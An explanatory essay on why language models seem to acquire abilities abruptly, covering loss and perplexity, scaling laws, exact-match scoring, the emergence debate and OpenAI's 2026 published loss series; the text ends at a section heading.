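# Why small increases in capability can move a task from unachievable to straightforward in language models

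## Loss, success rates and what counts as a jump

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell's *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) reports that a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) got 8% of three-digit additions right. The next larger version, with 175 billion parameters, got 80% right.

Developers improve language models largely by making them bigger and training them on more text. By some measures the improvement is gradual, but on particular tasks it is often abrupt, and this is true well beyond arithmetic. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that two models from November 2025 were only incrementally better than earlier ones, but in a way that "tips across an invisible capability line", making much harder programming problems solvable.

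Researchers have several explanations for sudden jumps in task performance. Small improvements in predicting text may make new tasks achievable. The jump may result from how the task is scored. Small gains in reliability may compound over the many steps of a long task, or models may learn some skills abruptly. Choosing between these explanations requires a few measurements and a clear definition of "jump".

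### How developers train a language model

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. "Chocolate" might be one token and "unachievable" three. After any stretch of text, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. It writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and predicting again.

Pretraining is the first stage of training. The parameters start as random numbers, and an algorithm adjusts them over a very large body of text so that the network gives a higher probability to the tokens that actually come next. Programmers choose the algorithm, but nobody writes in facts or rules of grammar. Developers find out what a model can do by testing it after training, as CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, explains.

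Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text well but does not reliably follow instructions. All later training is called post-training. Much of it is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes its more highly rewarded outputs more likely. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that reinforcement learning teaches skills such as solving science problems and writing code. Raschka (2026) says in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that pretraining gives the model knowledge and post-training lets the model access it.

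### Loss and perplexity

Loss measures how well a model predicts text. It is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each actual next token:

L = −(1/T) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T)

Here T is the number of tokens in the test text, and each p is the probability the model gave to the token at that position after reading everything before it. A lower loss is better. A loss of zero would mean the model had predicted every token with complete certainty, which is impossible for ordinary text.

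Raschka explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose that each word is one token and that a model gives them these made-up probabilities:

| Token | Probability the model gave it | Negative natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| I | 0.20 | 1.609 |
| really | 0.05 | 2.996 |
| like | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| chocolate | 0.02 | 3.912 |

The last column adds up to 9.210, and dividing by four gives a loss of 2.303. "Chocolate" alone accounts for more than two fifths of the total, because the logarithm heavily penalises a low probability on the correct token.

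Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. Here it is e^2.303, or 10, so on average the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The inverse, 0.1, is the geometric mean of the four probabilities (the fourth root of their product). Loss, perplexity and geometric mean probability therefore carry the same information. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), treats perplexity and loss as equivalent in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Loss is also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity.

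A seemingly small fall in loss of 0.1 raises the geometric mean probability per token by about 11%, whatever the starting loss. For example, a fall from 2.30 to 2.20 raises it from 0.100 to about 0.111.

Developers measure a model's loss on held-out text, which the model did not see in training, and the result depends on the kind of text. The same model can have very different losses on computer code and news articles. Loss also depends on how the model divides text into tokens. Longer tokens mean fewer predictions over the same passage, but each one is harder, so loss per token goes up even if the model is no worse. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) gives this as a reason for caution in comparing models from different developers, and adds that pretraining loss does not reflect post-training.

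### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates loss, or another score, to model size, data or computing power. Researchers train a series of models, record the loss of each and find the curve that fits. DeepMind's Chinchilla law of 2022 is a standard example:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The constant 1.69 is the part of the loss that no model could remove, because text is partly unpredictable. Doubling the parameters cuts the middle term by about a fifth, and doubling the data cuts the last term by slightly less. Other researchers have since revised the constants a little, but the general shape is the same.

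Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so the formula also links loss to computing power. It gives a loss of 2.13 for a model with 10 billion parameters and 200 billion training tokens. Ten times the parameters and ten times the data require a hundred times the computing power and lower the loss to 1.91. The fall of 0.22 is small for so much extra computing, but it is regular. Wei, Tay and colleagues note in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) that scaling curves for loss hold over more than seven orders of magnitude.

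Loss falls smoothly partly because it is an average over a huge number of tokens, so any one skill, even one that a model acquires suddenly, changes it very little. Loss also reflects partial progress. If the probability of a correct token rises from 1% to 2%, the loss on that token falls by 0.69, although the model would still almost always write something else. The usual explanation also relies on how often different regularities occur in text. Some, such as common grammar, appear everywhere, while others matter in one sentence out of millions. Larger models with more data learn increasingly rare regularities, each of which helps on fewer tokens, so the returns diminish steadily.

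### Success rate, exact match and capability index

Users mostly care whether a model completes a task. The success rate is the share of its attempts that are correct, and a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. A model that knows nothing can still score above zero by guessing, for example about 25% on questions with four possible answers.

Many benchmarks score by exact match, which counts an answer as correct only if every part of it is correct. If asked to add 456 and 789, a model that answers 1,246 instead of 1,245 gets no credit, the same as a model that answers with unrelated text. This is harsh, but it is often the practical standard because, as CSET points out, nearly managing a task is usually worth little more to a user than failing at it completely.

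A success rate cannot go below 0% or above 100%, which limits the shape of its curve. Suppose success rate rises with underlying ability along a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve common in statistics. Five models evenly spaced in ability might then score 2%, 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. The two middle steps account for most of the gain, even though all four steps in ability are equal. A threshold effect is a large change in success rate over a small range of an underlying measure.

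A single benchmark is informative only while models are on the steep part of its curve. A capability index avoids this limitation by combining a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. The best known is Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 37 benchmarks, according to Todd in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*. In the data behind Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scores 154, with an uncertainty range from about 152 to 158. Like IQ scores, these scores rank models, but the size of each step depends on the statistical model's assumptions, so a ten-point gain near the bottom need not be the same increase in ability as one near the top.

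### Three meanings of "jump"

People who call a result a jump may mean that the change was sharp, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that the new model does something different in kind. Much of the literature uses the word "emergent" for all three without distinguishing them. Wei and colleagues define an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have. CSET observes that this definition includes neither suddenness nor unpredictability, although their paper relies on both. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, name sharpness and unpredictability as separate properties. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) records another usage, which covers anything a model does without explicit training for it.

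Each of the three claims can be true without the others. The table shows this with invented histories of one skill, addition.

| What happens | Sharp? | Unforeseen? | Different in kind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-match accuracy leaps from 8% to 80%, as researchers had forecast from steady gains on single digits | Yes | No | No |
| Accuracy climbs a few points with each model and passes the level at which every forecaster expected it to stop | No | Yes | No |
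| Over many models, a general procedure for carrying digits slowly replaces memorised sums, as researchers had predicted | No | No | Yes |

Claims that a change was sharp and claims that it was unpredictable also need different evidence. A plotted curve can show whether a change was sharp, but whether anyone could have foreseen it depends on who was forecasting and what they knew. CSET describes forecasting competitions run by the Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt, in which researchers in 2021 dramatically underestimated how models would perform on certain tasks a year later. Their 2022 forecasts for 2023 were much more accurate. Fitting a formula to a jump afterwards does not show that anyone could have forecast it, a point CSET raises against the smoother scores that Schaeffer and colleagues devised. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki describes OpenAI's large training runs as experiments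 whose results sometimes surprise the company.

A difference in kind is the hardest of the three to establish. Krakauer and colleagues would reserve "emergence" for cases where successful performance comes with a new internal organisation that allows a shorter description of the system. For example, pressure and total mass describe a body of water without tracking its separate molecules, and that description doesn't depend on any abrupt change. On this view, a benchmark score can't establish emergence by itself, however steeply it rises, and researchers also have to find the new organisation inside the network.

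### How the horizontal axis changes the picture

Whether a jump looks abrupt or gradual depends on how the results are graphed. Wei and colleagues put the training of the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 at 2.3 × 10²² operations and that of the 175-billion-parameter version at 3.1 × 10²³. On a linear axis of computing power, the smaller model sits 7% of the way from zero to the larger one, so the rise from 8% to 80% is spread over the remaining 93% and looks gradual. Researchers usually prefer a logarithmic axis, on which each equal step multiplies computing power by ten. If that axis starts at 10²⁰ operations, the same rise fits into the last third, after a long flat stretch, and looks abrupt. The results include no model between these two, so they cannot show whether the ability would have arrived gradually.

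Wei and colleagues note that an ability may appear with less computing power if the training data are better, and they suggest treating emergence as a function of many correlated variables rather than computing power alone. They also plotted some results against perplexity, which closely tracked computing power in the models they used, but warned that the correlation might not last.

Reinforcement learning has since weakened the link between pretraining loss and capability. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A plot of capability against loss shows this 22-point gain as a vertical line, while a plot against release date spreads it over about eleven months.

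Release dates introduce a different problem because they depend on how much companies spend and when they choose to publish. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index began rising nearly twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models and reinforcement learning took hold. OpenAI's published loss figures bend much later. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) find loss falling about seven times faster from early 2026 than over the preceding years. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against computing power. If OpenAI's training runs also started growing faster in 2026, the bend could shrink or disappear on that graph.

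## The case that small falls in loss open new tasks, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of its own models for the first time, in Pachocki's essay *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The series starts with GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and runs to GPT-6.2 Astra and a further model that OpenAI has not released. Over four years the loss fell from about 0.99 to below 0.8. That fall is modest compared with the gain in capability, from a chatbot to a system that settles open problems in mathematics, but Pachocki thinks the two are closely connected. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes the essay's central claim that "the main way new surprising capabilities emerge is by progress on compression".

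### Why better prediction should bring new abilities

Any model that predicts tokens can be used to compress text into fewer bits. If a sender and a receiver have the same model, the sender only needs to transmit enough bits to pick each actual token out of the model's predictions. A token with a probability of one half takes one bit, and a token with a probability of one in a thousand takes about ten. Dividing the loss by 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) gives the average number of bits per token, so 1,000 tokens take about 1,313 bits at GPT-4's loss of 0.91 and 1,096 bits at a loss of 0.76.

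Text is compressible because it contains regularities, and a model can exploit some of these only if it can do the work that produced them. For example, a programmer might test a function with the line "assert median([3, 9, 4]) == 4", which checks that the function returns 4, the middle value. A model that has learned only what test code looks like will spread its probability for the last token over many small numbers, while a model that can find the middle value will put nearly all of it on 4. The second model has a lower loss and can also compute a median, although nobody trained it specifically to do so.

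Gwern Branwen, an independent essayist, made a detailed version of this argument in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), shortly after GPT-3 appeared. In Branwen's account, a model first learns how common each letter is, then which words exist, then which words tend to appear together. Learning these things is easy and removes most of the loss. The rest depends on subtler things, such as whether a character in a story is still alive. In one of Branwen's examples, a model has to choose between "he" and "she" in a sentence about a woman eating ice cream. Always choosing correctly instead of guessing lowers the loss by less than 0.02 bits per character, but any reader would notice the difference immediately. If Branwen is right, the last small reductions in loss matter most, because they come from the hardest parts of the text.

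A small fall in average loss can therefore come from a large change at a single token. Suppose a 1,000-token proof depends on one idea, which the model has to introduce at a particular token. If the probability of that token rises from 0.1% to 50%, the model goes from almost never finding the idea to finding it half the time, but the average loss over the proof falls by only ln(500)/1,000, or about 0.006. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 is about 24 times as large.

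A small fall in loss could make an unachievable task straightforward in this way, but the example is invented and assumes that the improvement happens at the token that matters.

Pachocki acknowledges that developers use many other techniques, but describes them as mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from training the compressor. One of these, chain-of-thought reasoning, has a model write out intermediate steps before it answers. This helps greatly with many problems, but Pachocki writes that it does not reduce perplexity, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The loss series therefore leaves out gains from reasoning at length. It also leaves out reinforcement learning, as Kaplan pointed out in a reply that included Anthropic's own falling loss curve.

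### What each fall in loss brought

The table pairs the published losses with the abilities that appeared around the same time. The third column shows each loss as a geometric mean probability.

| Model | Loss on OpenAI's held-out code | Mean probability per token | New ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 0.37 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 0.40 | A pass on a simulated bar exam, on which GPT-3.5 scored near the bottom |
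| OpenAI's newest models | below 0.80 | above 0.45 | Transformative work in mathematics and cybersecurity |
| A model that reached 0.76 | about 0.76 | 0.47 | Groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 0.50 to 0.51 | Expected to be transformative, but of unknown kind |

*OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports the four measured losses and the abilities at losses below 0.8. The entry on conversation comes from *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026), and the bar exam result comes from OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. At a loss of 0.69, perplexity would be almost exactly 2, so the model would be about as uncertain, on average, as someone predicting a coin toss.

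Mathematics is the most striking case. Huxiu's *留给人类的时间不多了，AI领域2027年或迎来“雪崩式”加速* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site, reports that OpenAI had been testing its models on open problems for more than a year. When loss reached about 0.76, solutions began to appear one after another in the company's Slack threads. Staff who had worked in mathematics found this almost surreal.

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved the Erdős unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* followed with ten more results, each of which solved a long-standing open problem or made substantial progress on one. It does not give the loss of the model behind these ten results, so they cannot be placed exactly on the scale.

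This history fits a threshold effect somewhere near 0.76, but it would look the same if several things had improved together. The loss figures describe base models, while the mathematical results came from systems that had also had post-training. Two models with nearly equal loss can differ widely in ability, as Lorica's comparison of GPT-4o and o3 showed. The table also has only four measured rows, and people matched abilities to the losses after the models existed.

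Branwen had already remarked that nothing marks a particular loss as the useful one. A graph of loss looks the same at 0.76 as at 0.86. People learn that a particular value matters by testing a model that has reached it. This leaves open whether anyone could have known beforehand.

Models' ability to do complex reasoning without writing out their steps does seem to follow loss more continuously. Huxiu reports that an OpenAI study from November 2026 found this ability improving steadily as pretraining loss fell. Because the study covers a series of models, it supports the link between loss and ability better than a single dramatic success does. It also suggests that an ability can improve gradually even while the tasks that depend on it seem to become achievable suddenly.

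For the range from 0.68 to 0.70, Pachocki extrapolates from recent progress. In the passage Davidmanheim quotes, Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities but does not know what they will be. He warns that today's tests may not cover them. He also thinks AI could produce a similar avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

The expectation assumes that loss can fall that far. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists an "unknown floor" among the difficulties that Pachocki's essay acknowledges. The floor is the part of the loss that no model could remove, and its level affects how large the recent progress was. If the floor for OpenAI's test code were 0.50, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would have eliminated 37% of the removable loss. If it were 0.65, the same fall would have eliminated 58%, and the loss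 could never go below 0.65.

### What the loss implies for a thousand tokens

Multiplying probabilities over a long text makes the improvement look much larger. The probability of reproducing a particular 1,000-token text is e^−910 at a loss of 0.91 and e^−760 at a loss of 0.76. The fall of 0.15 makes the text e^150 times more probable, or about 10^65 times.

A model's success rate on a task of this length depends on the combined probability of all the acceptable programs, whereas loss depends only on the one that a programmer happened to write. Thousands of different programs can do the same job, with different variable names or with the same steps in another order. The model does not need to write the programmer's exact text, and even at the lower loss it never would, because the probability is about one in 10^330. The fall in loss therefore does not imply that the task has become 10^65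 times easier.

The factor also doesn't show where the improvement occurred. If it is spread evenly, the probability of every token rises by 16%, from 0.40 to 0.47. But suppose that 150 of the 1,000 tokens are in comments, the notes that programmers leave for one another, and the model has learned their style. If its probability for each of these tokens rises from 10% to 27%, that accounts for almost the whole factor of e^150, but it wouldn't help the model write a working program. In the earlier proof example, by contrast, an improvement at a single token raised the success rate from 0.1% to 50% and accounted for only about 6 of the 150 units in the exponent.

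Larsen and colleagues imagine a very capable model that never writes the letter Z, as an extreme example of how a model can have a high loss and still be useful. It would give zero probability to any token containing that letter. Since the negative logarithm of zero is infinite, its loss would be infinite, but users would barely notice. No developer would build such a model by accident, but the example shows that loss penalises a model for failures that have little to do with the tasks people set it.

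The argument from loss to tasks must therefore also assume that much of the improvement in prediction occurs on the tokens that decide whether an answer works. Branwen's account gives a reason to believe this, which is that models learn the easy regularities first. Testing the assumption would require measuring loss separately for different kinds of tokens, such as those in a program's comments and those in the lines that determine its output. OpenAI's published figures are averages over all tokens, so they don't provide this breakdown.

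### The acceleration in 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, analysed how loss changed over time across the 13 models whose losses OpenAI had published. Cotra, Denain and their colleague Tom Cunningham fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until then, and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. They left OpenAI's unreleased internal model out of the fit, so the acceleration does not depend on it.

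The earlier rate of decline in loss raises the mean probability per token by about 2% a year, and the later rate raises it by 17%. A fall of 0.15, the distance from GPT-4 to the model at 0.76, would take nearly seven years at the earlier rate and less than one at the later rate. If the later rate continued, a developer starting at 0.76 would reach 0.70 in about five months and 0.68 in about six. This estimate extends a straight line from nine months of data, and the decline must eventually slow as loss approaches its floor.

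Progress was also less even than the slower line suggests. GPT-4's loss was about 0.08 lower than GPT-3.5's, a bigger drop than the fitted line gives for the whole period from late 2022 to February 2026. Loss then changed little for years. Zvi Mowshowitz points out on his blog, Don't Worry About the Vase, that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses although they were released almost three years apart. GPT-4.5, a larger model from early 2025, did better than its immediate successors, and OpenAI did not match it until GPT-5.5. On this reading, sustained improvement in pretraining resumed with GPT-5.3.

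This is a problem for the view that falls in loss explain most new abilities. OpenAI's models improved a great deal between 2023 and late 2025, when loss was almost flat, and Mowshowitz attributes nearly all of that progress to post-training and the shift to reasoning models. The evidence for the view comes mainly from the start and end of the series, when loss and ability changed together.

The cause of the faster decline is not settled. More computing power, better data and better training methods would all lower the loss. AI may have contributed to the methods. According to Huxiu, one researcher on the pretraining of GPT-6.2 Astra said that a key insight came out of discussions with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Another said that an algorithmic idea worked only after Codex suggested changes to it. These accounts suggest how better models could have helped lower the loss further, but they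 don't show how much AI contributed.

### Doubts about the measurements

A four-year series is useful only if OpenAI measured every model the same way on suitable text. Critics have raised several concerns about whether it did.

Don't Worry About the Vase notes that OpenAI acknowledges having only a small amount of held-out data. Random error is probably the lesser problem. If the test set had 100,000 tokens and the loss on individual tokens had a standard deviation of 2, the standard error of the average would be about 0.006. That is enough to obscure a few months of progress at the old rate, but much too small to produce a fall of 0.15. Comparisons between models are more precise, because all of them are tested on the same text and have high loss on many of the same passages.

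The test set is small and comes from OpenAI's own codebase, so it could also be unrepresentative. A newer model might predict this code better because it was trained on more code, or on code that used the same recent software libraries. Raschka expects some future gains in pretraining to come from working out how much code to include in the training mix. Changing the mix could lower the loss on a test set of code considerably without improving predictions of other text as much.

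In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied how the ability of open-weight models changes over time when perplexity stays the same. The results were similar whether Ivanov measured perplexity on code, web text or miscellaneous pretraining data, which is somewhat reassuring about the choice of test text. But OpenAI's training mix may differ from those models', so a loss series for OpenAI's models on ordinary prose would be a more direct check.

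The tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, is another possible source of error. OpenAI used cl100k, which has a vocabulary of roughly 100,000 tokens, for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and switched to o200k, which has roughly 200,000, with GPT-4o. A larger vocabulary allows longer tokens, which raise the loss per token. Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that OpenAI's graph may not correct for the switch.

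If OpenAI did not correct for the new tokenizer, the graph would understate how much the models of 2024 and 2025 improved. Suppose the new tokenizer divided the test code into 5% fewer tokens. GPT-4's loss of 0.91 would become 0.96 in the new units, although its predictions were no worse. Part of the flat stretch after GPT-4 would then be an artefact of the change in units. Progress would still have accelerated in 2026, but to roughly four times the earlier rate instead of seven. The switch happened in 2024, so it cannot explain the steep fall two years later.

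Loss per token is harder to compare between companies than between one company's models. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. If two models give a passage the same probability, with a total loss of 240, but one divides it into 250 tokens and the other into 300, their losses per token are 0.96 and 0.80. That gap is larger than the one between GPT-4 and the model at 0.76, even though both models predict the passage equally well.

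Dividing the total by the number of characters solves that problem, since both models then score 0.24. Several OpenAI employees responded to the criticism by saying that this adjustment is not hard, and Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could fairly easily create a shared test set. This matters in practice because Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits, based partly on perplexity, that they will not cross until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour.

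Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who has written about AI scaling, raised the broadest objection, that the shape of the graph may be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that it could be. The known problems seem too small to explain the whole fall. A missing tokenizer correction would, if anything, make OpenAI's long-term progress look smaller than it was, and random error could not produce so large a change. The most serious alternative explanation is still a shift in training data towards code like OpenAI's own, which could lower the loss in 2026 without a matching gain in general ability.

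### New abilities or steadier ones

Even if the measurements are sound, a lower loss need not mean that a model can do something its predecessor could not. In the years after GPT-3, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argued, contrary to Branwen, that larger models mostly make existing abilities more reliable. A small model might write one coherent paragraph among many poor ones, and a larger model would write coherent ones regularly. If so, an ability would seem to arrive when it became reliable enough for people to depend on.

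Branwen's argument suggests that the older model failed because it had not yet learned something the task requires, while Nostalgebraist's suggests that it had learned it but used it unreliably. A researcher cannot tell which is true from a few failed attempts. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, a researcher who tries it 100 times has about a 1% chance of seeing a success, and if every attempt fails, will reasonably report that the model cannot solve it.

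OpenAI's mathematical results provide a partial test. One of the ten problems that its model Astra solved concerned sofic groups. A group is an algebraic structure that describes symmetries, and a sofic group is one that can be approximated by rearrangements of finite sets. Mathematicians had wondered for more than two decades whether every group is sofic, and Astra proved that some are not. After the announcement, two models that predated it, OpenAI's Sol and Anthropic's Fable, proved the same thing in their ordinary chat interfaces. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Mowshowitz takes this as a sign that earlier models could already have produced proofs that nobody had asked them for.

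That supports nostalgebraist for at least one problem, but the comparison was not quite fair. People who gave the problem to Sol and Fable already knew that an AI model could solve it and which way the answer went. Astra attempted a range of open problems without that information. A better test would give older models the whole original list, with the same number of attempts and no indication of which problems Astra had solved. If they solved nearly as many, the change near 0.76 would be due more to what researchers chose to ask than to the fall in loss.

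## The case that sudden jumps come from how success is scored

Researchers choose how to score answers, and that choice can make a gradual improvement look like a jump. Schaeffer and colleagues made this argument in 2023 about models that are now several generations old. The results they disputed are still useful because those results cover many sizes of otherwise similar models.

### The jumps that researchers reported from 2020 to 2022

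*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) introduced GPT-3. OpenAI's researchers trained eight versions of different sizes and gave each one ten arithmetic tests of 2,000 random problems, such as "What is 48 plus 76?" Only the exact answer counted. In the results below, they put 50 solved examples before each question, a method called few-shot prompting.

| Parameters | Two-digit addition | Three-digit addition |
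|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.0% | 0.15% |
| 350 million | 4.1% | 0.45% |
| 760 million | 3.5% | 0.30% |
| 1.3 billion | 4.5% | 0.55% |
| 2.7 billion | 8.9% | 0.75% |
| 6.7 billion | 11.9% | 0.90% |
| 13 billion | 55.5% | 8.4% |
| 175 billion | 100% | 80.4% |

Below 13 billion parameters, every version got less than 1% of the three-digit sums right. The largest version also solved about a quarter of four-digit sums and a tenth of five-digit ones. It had probably not memorised the answers, because the researchers searched the training data for the 2,000 three-digit addition problems and found only 17. The model also often made mistakes such as not carrying a 1, which suggests that it was calculating.

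Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) set this result beside two others in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, guessing scores 25%. Versions of DeepMind's Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, and the version with 280 billion scored 60%. Google's program-writing models improved very little over two orders of magnitude in size, but then the share of their programs that solved the problem rose from 6% at 68 billion parameters to 13% at 138 billion. Ganguli and colleagues compared abrupt abilities to daily weather and smooth loss to seasonal averages, which are easier to predict.

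Wei and colleagues catalogued many more cases. The table lists some of them, with the smallest model in each family that performed clearly better than chance.

| Ability | Model | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
| Answering MMLU questions | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
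| Giving true answers to questions that invite false ones (TruthfulQA) | Gopher | 280 billion |
| Judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences (Word in Context) | PaLM | 540 billion |

For example, GPT-3 failed the Word in Context task at every size, and its developers suspected that the model's design or training objective was at fault. Google's PaLM had the same general design and succeeded once it was large enough.

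Wei and colleagues also reviewed 210 tasks in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests from many contributors. They labelled 67 as emergent, meaning that models performed at about chance level up to some size and well above it beyond that. Of these, 25 first became possible with GPT-3 or Google's LaMDA, and 42 only with PaLM. Since "about chance level" is a matter of judgement, two of the researchers had to agree on every label. They found no clear pattern in which tasks were emergent. A fairly low share of arithmetic and mathematics tasks were, although addition had been one of the first examples of emergence.

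### How exact match turns steady progress into a jump

Schaeffer and colleagues start from the assumption that a model's loss on each token of an answer falls smoothly as the model grows. For illustration they use a power law:

loss per token = (N/c)^−a

N is the number of parameters, and c and a are positive constants that depend on the task. The probability of getting a token right is p = e^−loss, by the definition of loss, and it rises smoothly as N grows.

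Now suppose that a question has one right answer, which is L tokens long. (L stood for loss in earlier formulas, but here it is a length.) If the model has the same chance of getting each token right, whatever happens with the others, its chance of getting them all right is p multiplied by itself L times:

exact-match success rate = p^L

The table works this out for an answer of five tokens.

| p | Loss per token | Average number of tokens right | Exact match |
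|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1.61 | 1.0 | 0.03% |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 2.5 | 3% |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 4.0 | 33% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 4.75 | 77% |

Suppose an answer has five tokens and a model has probability p of getting each one right. Raising p from 0.2 to 0.5 increases the exact-match score by only about three percentage points. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.8 adds about 30 points, and raising it from 0.8 to 0.95 adds about 45. Giving credit for each correct token would show steady progress, because the average number of correct tokens rises in proportion to p, by 1.5, 1.5 and 0.75.

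Longer answers delay the rise. At p = 0.8, the success rate is 33% for five tokens but only about 1% for twenty. To reach 33% on the twenty-token answer, the model's loss per token would have to fall to a quarter of its value, because the success rate depends only on length multiplied by loss. If loss follows the power law, a longer answer moves the curve to the right on a logarithmic axis of model size without changing its shape, so the rise is no steeper. This explains why small models might score almost nothing over a wide range of sizes, and a test with few questions will usually record such low rates as zero.

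Multiple-choice questions can produce a jump in another way. The usual rule gives full credit if the model assigns the right option the highest probability, and no credit otherwise. On a question with two options, a model goes from no credit to full credit when the probability it assigns the right one rises from 49% to 51%. If this happens on many of a test's questions at about the same model size, the total score jumps.

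Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors on different tokens are not independent. If a model gets every digit right on half of the sums in a test, but gets each digit right only 60% of the time on the other half, its average p is 0.8. The formula then predicts a 33% success rate on five-token answers, but the real rate would be 54%. The formula is a guide to the shape of the curve, but it can be far off for a particular test.

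### Testing the argument on GPT-3, BIG-Bench and vision models

If scoring creates the jumps, scoring the same answers differently should remove them. Schaeffer and colleagues tested this with four models from the GPT-3 family, ranging from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. They asked the models to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When they scored answers by exact match, accuracy on answers of four or five digits jumped at the largest model size.

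"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" rescored models' arithmetic answers by token edit distance, the fewest tokens that must be added, removed or replaced to correct an answer. If each digit is a token and the right answer is 1,245, then 1,246 is one edit away and 9,873 is four. By this measure, the models improved steadily as they grew. On larger test sets, even the smallest models beat chance by exact match, which counts only fully correct answers. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as it would if each token had the same independent chance of being right.

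Since the answers were identical, only the scoring could have changed the shape of the curve. The smoothness of the improvement is less certain, because most of the gain occurred between the two largest models, with no measurements in between. Those models had 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, a 26-fold difference.

The next test covered BIG-Bench as a whole. If jumps came from the models, they should appear under most reasonable scores. Schaeffer and colleagues first looked for jumps with a formula that divides the total change in a score by the typical change from one model size to the next, so that a single large step gives a high value. They found signs of a jump under at most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred scores. They then checked a list of emergent abilities that Wei had labelled by hand, and more than 92% of these appeared under two scores, exact match and the usual multiple-choice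 rule.

The 92% figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all BIG-Bench tasks use these two rules, since both are very common. Exact match also doesn't always produce a jump. One of GPT-3's tests gave the model a word with its letters rotated, such as "lyinevitab" for "inevitably", and counted only the exact word as correct. Scores across the eight model sizes, from smallest to largest, were 5%, 9%, 11%, 15%, 17%, 22%, 28% and 38%.

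Chance may also explain some of the catalogued jumps. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 scoring metrics and results from about ten model families. That makes nearly 90,000 combinations, and a few would show a sudden rise by chance alone.

More direct evidence came from LaMDA, whose answers to BIG-Bench questions were public. On several multiple-choice tasks, its accuracy jumped at the largest model sizes. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored these tasks with the Brier score, the jumps disappeared. For a question with two options, this score is the squared difference between 1 and the probability the model gave the right option. If that probability rises from 49% to 51%, the model's answer changes from wrong to right, but its Brier score improves only from 0.26 to 0.24.

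Finally, the researchers set out to create jumps in models that recognise or reproduce images, where they knew of no reports of abrupt abilities. They trained a series of small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs. Average error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but the number of photographs with error below a fixed cutoff rose sharply at a certain size. They did something similar with networks that identify handwritten characters. Accuracy on single characters rose steadily, but the share of three-character sequences that a network got entirely right seemed to rise suddenly.

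These experiments show that a scoring rule can create a jump. They don't show that scoring caused any particular jump in a language model, and Schaeffer and colleagues did not claim that they did. They wrote that language models might still have emergent abilities, and that some of the reported ones appeared to be mirages. Many of the reported cases came from PaLM, Gopher and Chinchilla, which outside researchers could not access at the time.

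### When only a complete answer is useful

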